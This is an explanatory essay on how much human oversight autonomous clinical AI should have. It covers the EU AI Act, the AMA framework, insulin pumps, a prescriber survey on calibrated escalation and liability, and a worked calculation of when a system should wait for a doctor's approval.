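The AI moves from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's autonomy scale at patient 101. From then on, the physician can find a mistake but can no longer prevent it.

If the physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without a mistake, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Checking a weekly sample after that finds mistakes slowly. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week (an invented number) and 1% were wrong, the first mistake would typically take five or six weeks to turn up. A reviewer can catch only mistakes that show in the file, so if a patient left out something important, the physician would probably approve the prescription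 too.

### Europe and the professional bodies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) covers human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes most AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Developers must design the system so that the people using it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article does not require a person to approve each action. A sedation system that worked alone could comply if a trained nurse could see what it was doing and switch it off.

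These duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the requirements would not apply to them directly, so the date may change again.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, released a framework for agentic AI on 13 October 2026. Kallur, in the *National Law Review*, summarises its four questions for health care providers: what clinical function the AI performs; what shows that it can do so, and what happens if it fails; what it may do, and under what oversight; and who is responsible for the outcome. The framework is voluntary, and its central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and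 maintained through demonstrated performance". Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's health regulator takes a similar approach. The regulator will assess an AI system separately for each clinical activity, but requires physician oversight at every level.

The AMA is less flexible about licences. In November, its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* gave the answer "Not AI". The two positions are compatible only if the authority to perform a task is separate from a licence to practise, much as a nurse may adjust a pump on a doctor's order. The AMA also has an interest in the outcome, since it represents physicians, whose work the software might replace.

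State medical boards have not settled their view. KFF reports that in October their federation began drafting recommendations for AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no direct supervision. The recommendations will not be binding either, although boards and legislators could adopt them.

### Devices that act without asking

Automated insulin delivery systems are allowed to change a patient's dose within fixed limits. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts the pump's background insulin in response. The FDA approved the first such system in 2016. A device that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so asking a clinician before each one would be impractical.

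A doctor and patient choose the settings in advance, and the software can change the insulin dose only within them. If the sensor fails, or the pump has run at its automatic maximum for hours without bringing the glucose down, the device sounds an alarm and defaults to a preset rate.

This is safe enough because the goal is nearly always the same, each step is small, and a new reading soon shows whether the last step was a mistake. A question about the goal would therefore usually be worth almost nothing. When the goal does change, for example before exercise, the patient tells the device, which then aims for a higher glucose level. The noon operation would cause no trouble if doctors told the sedation software about their plans as reliably as patients tell the device about theirs.

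Sedation has some of the same features. A system could make small dose changes to keep a patient at a target set by a doctor, and the nurses' scores would show whether it was working. Choosing the target is different, because no pump or monitor measurement would show that the target was wrong.

In drug treatment, an intermediate arrangement lets the system act unless a doctor objects. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. In that trial, an algorithm read laboratory results and prescribed a drug to prevent a complication of bone marrow transplants, and a doctor could veto the prescription.

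### What prescribers would accept

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners. The researchers recruited through email lists at several institutions, but most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and only four worked in critical care. The researchers also expect that people with strong negative views were more likely to reply. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to one group of clinicians, 86% of whom already use AI at work.

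The first questions were about AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off. Support depended on the drug, the patient and whether the prescription was new:

| Type of prescription | Support, patients without complex conditions | Support, medically complex patients |
|---|---|---|
| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Refill of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, low-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
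| New prescription, high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |

Outside the first row, more than 83% were opposed. Utah's renewal pilot falls in or near the category with the most support. The acne pilot issues new prescriptions for drugs that are probably low-risk, a category that almost nobody in this sample supported.

The researchers then described a mechanism that stops the AI and sends the case to a clinician when its calibrated confidence drops below a set level. Calibrated means that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The strongest answer, chosen by 67.4% of respondents, was that they would not permit AI to prescribe without such a mechanism. That figure may include people who would not permit it even with one, because the survey did not offer "I would not permit it either way" as an answer. The low support in the table suggests that many respondents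 would have chosen it.

Respondents also rated the safety of two systems against one that never escalates, on a scale where 3 meant about equally safe. The system with calibrated confidence averaged 3.71 and the one with uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.06, so clinicians thought unreliable escalation was less safe than none. They may have feared that a clinician would be less careful if they expected the software to escalate cases. The systems were named "Calibrated" and "Uncalibrated", which may have influenced the answers slightly.

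Respondents disagreed about who should set the confidence level. Regulators, independent clinical boards and similar bodies together received 59.5% of the choices, and AI companies received 5.3%.

### What should an escalated case show?

The same survey described two reasons for low confidence. Either several drugs are reasonable and the evidence doesn't clearly favour one, or the AI's training data included few patients like this one. About 60% of respondents said the two situations called for fundamentally different approaches, and another 10% saw minor differences. The next table gives the two most popular choices for what the clinician should see.

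| What the screen should show | Several reasonable drugs | Unfamiliar kind of patient |
|---|---|---|
| The competing options, with the AI's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues argue that an AI with no sound basis for a recommendation should not make one, because a clinician may follow it anyway. Their respondents shifted toward this view, but fewer than half chose it, and some wrote that they wanted both.

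Neither situation covers goal uncertainty. On the morning of the noon operation, neither a list of drugs nor a page of clinical data would show the doctor what is missing. When the system escalates a case like this, it should state the open question and what it has already checked. One respondent raised this problem, writing that "medical records are often incomplete or contain information that is not accurate/current".

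### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

LaRocco and colleagues also described a patient who has a serious reaction to a drug that an AI prescribed. Respondents rated how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient each were, from 0 to 5. In two versions the AI acted without telling anyone how confident it was. In the other two it escalated the case, and the clinician agreed and recorded why.

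In all four versions, respondents assigned more responsibility on average to the three organisations than to the two individuals. The gap was narrowest when the AI had escalated with low confidence and the clinician had agreed. However, the average for individuals understates the responsibility assigned to the clinician because it includes the patient, who received the lowest rating every time despite having consented.

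When the AI acted alone, respondents blamed the company more if the AI had been highly confident, by 0.29 points on a five-point scale, but when a clinician had approved the prescription, high AI confidence reduced blame of the clinician by 0.16 points. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when they knowingly decide under uncertainty. That is plausible, but 0.16 points is a small difference, and how people rate an invented case may not predict what they would accept in a lawsuit.

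The main worry in the written comments was that blame would fall on the clinician by default, and one respondent wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." When the AMA (2026) surveyed physicians about AI, clear rules on liability also ranked highest among the regulatory steps that would build their trust. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November the AMA adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice. Under the same policy, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

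Liability matters to the calculation because it changes how doctors answer queries and how often companies' software sends them. A doctor who will be blamed for a wrong awakening, but not for a missed trial, has reason to give more weight to the harm of waking the patient, which raises the threshold for lowering the dose. A company that is liable only when its software acts alone has reason to escalate nearly everything to the doctor, which protects the company but uses up the doctor's attention. The AMA's framework tries to avoid both problems by assigning responsibility according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under that rule, a doctor who had ten seconds and an incomplete record would bear little responsibility.

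### The case for and against sign-off

The argument for requiring a clinician's approval is strongest where the system's numbers could be badly wrong. If a designer badly understates the harm of wrongly lowering sedation, the system will keep waking the wrong patients. Nothing in the calculation will reveal the error, but a doctor who is asked first can notice it. Requiring approval also makes clear who made the decision, and it doesn't depend on agreement about utilities.

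In a survey by Sermo, a social network for physicians, 99% of the doctors said that doctors should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. None said that AI should manage routine clinical decisions without oversight.

On the other side, a 2026 viewpoint in *JAMA* argues that in thinking tasks such as diagnosis, AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors with or without AI. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes the viewpoint's prediction that the gap will widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills. Its writers include Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, and Neal Khosla, who runs a health technology company, so they have an interest too. If they are right about diagnosis, a doctor who overrules the software will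 more often make the result worse, but their argument is weaker when a decision depends on goals that nobody has recorded.

The more practical objection is that clinicians may give a required signature without reviewing anything. The online chapter *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls "human-in-the-loop" a compliance phrase found in policies and vendor contracts. Volume explains a good deal of the lack of review. Suppose a clinic's software prepares 300 renewals a day, three of them wrong. A doctor who spent two minutes on each would need ten hours. At ten seconds each, the doctor would finish in 50 minutes but might catch only one mistake in ten, or 0.3 a day.

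In the same 50 minutes, the doctor could spend two minutes reviewing each of the 25 renewals about which the software is least confident. Suppose a proper review catches nine mistakes in ten. If those 25 include two of the three mistakes, the doctor catches 1.8 a day. If the software's confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, the 25 include only 0.25 of a mistake on average, and the doctor catches about 0.2. Selective review is much better than signing everything if the confidence is calibrated and slightly worse if it isn't, so the respondents have good reason to distrust uncalibrated escalation.

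LaRocco and colleagues accept that their conditions leave little of what people usually mean by autonomy, and they intend this. They also discuss the objection that narrow limits might make AI prescribing safe enough without a reliable measure of confidence for each decision. Regulators let people use drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and they control self-driving cars mainly by limiting where the cars operate and investigating incidents afterwards. Insulin pumps and the short list of treatments in the acne pilot support this objection. It is weaker for tasks where a mistake takes a long time to show or can't be undone.

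### Is a rule a calculation made in advance?

A rule that requires approval for every dose reduction is easier to defend as a judgement about how far to trust the system's probabilities than in the terms used so far. In those terms it looks irrational, because it stops the system from acting alone however probable it is that the reduction is right, which would make sense only if the harm from a wrong reduction were infinite.

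Suppose the system estimates a 0.95 probability that the team wants the patient awake. It can lower the dose on its own or wait for a doctor's approval. Assume that 53% of answers arrive in time, that answers are always right, and that asking subtracts 1 point from the score. The table shows the expected scores if the true probability differs from 0.95. The last column assumes that the doctor approves every request without reading it.

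| True probability of "awake" | Lower the dose alone | Wait for a doctor who checks | Wait for a doctor who doesn't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.90 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

Waiting for a doctor who checks is better whenever the true probability that the system is right is below about 0.93. So the rule helps if a system that reports 95% is right only 92% of the time, and most hospitals could not rule that out for new software. The rule loses 1.2 points a morning if the system's 95% is accurate, and gains 4.1 if the true figure is 85%. The last column shows how much the rule depends on a real review. A doctor who signs without reading provides almost no protection when the system is overconfident, and delays the right decision when it is not.

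On this reading, a rule should loosen as evidence accumulates, which is the reasoning behind Utah's stages and the AMA's idea of earned authority. This takes a fair amount of evidence. If the system is wrong on 5 of its first 100 mornings, the true probability that it is right could lie between 0.89 and 0.98, a range that includes the point where the better choice switches between asking and acting. With 25 wrong in 500, the range narrows to about 0.93 to 0.97, and a hospital could just about justify letting the system act alone.

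A rule made in advance can't account for every individual case. If the same approval rule covered the patient with falling blood pressure, it would delay a treatment that should start at once. Hospitals already avoid this delay with standing orders. A doctor writes down a target and limits, and a nurse adjusts the drug within them, so the doctor still makes the decision, but in advance. Software could work under the same kind of order, as an insulin pump does.

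Some rules do not depend on a calculation of whether asking is worthwhile. To identify them, a designer can ask whether people would keep the rule if the software never made a mistake. Most would probably drop the limits on an insulin pump, but far fewer would let software decide, however accurately, that a patient should not be resuscitated, because that decision belongs to the patient. Laws that reserve therapy for licensed humans may rest partly on a similar belief about who should provide care. Greater accuracy would not remove the reason for such rules, so the designer should treat them as fixed and leave them out of the calculation.

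Calculating what a question is worth is still useful when a rule requires a clinician's approval, because required approvals compete with other questions for the same doctor's attention. A hospital that adds a sign-off rule should count the queries that go unanswered as a result.

The system can also get more information from the approvals it has to request anyway. If it offers only "confirm" and "reject", the noon operation will come up only if the doctor happens to think of it. The system could also ask whether the patient should stay deeply sedated this morning and accept "I don't know" as an answer, which would take the doctor a few more seconds.
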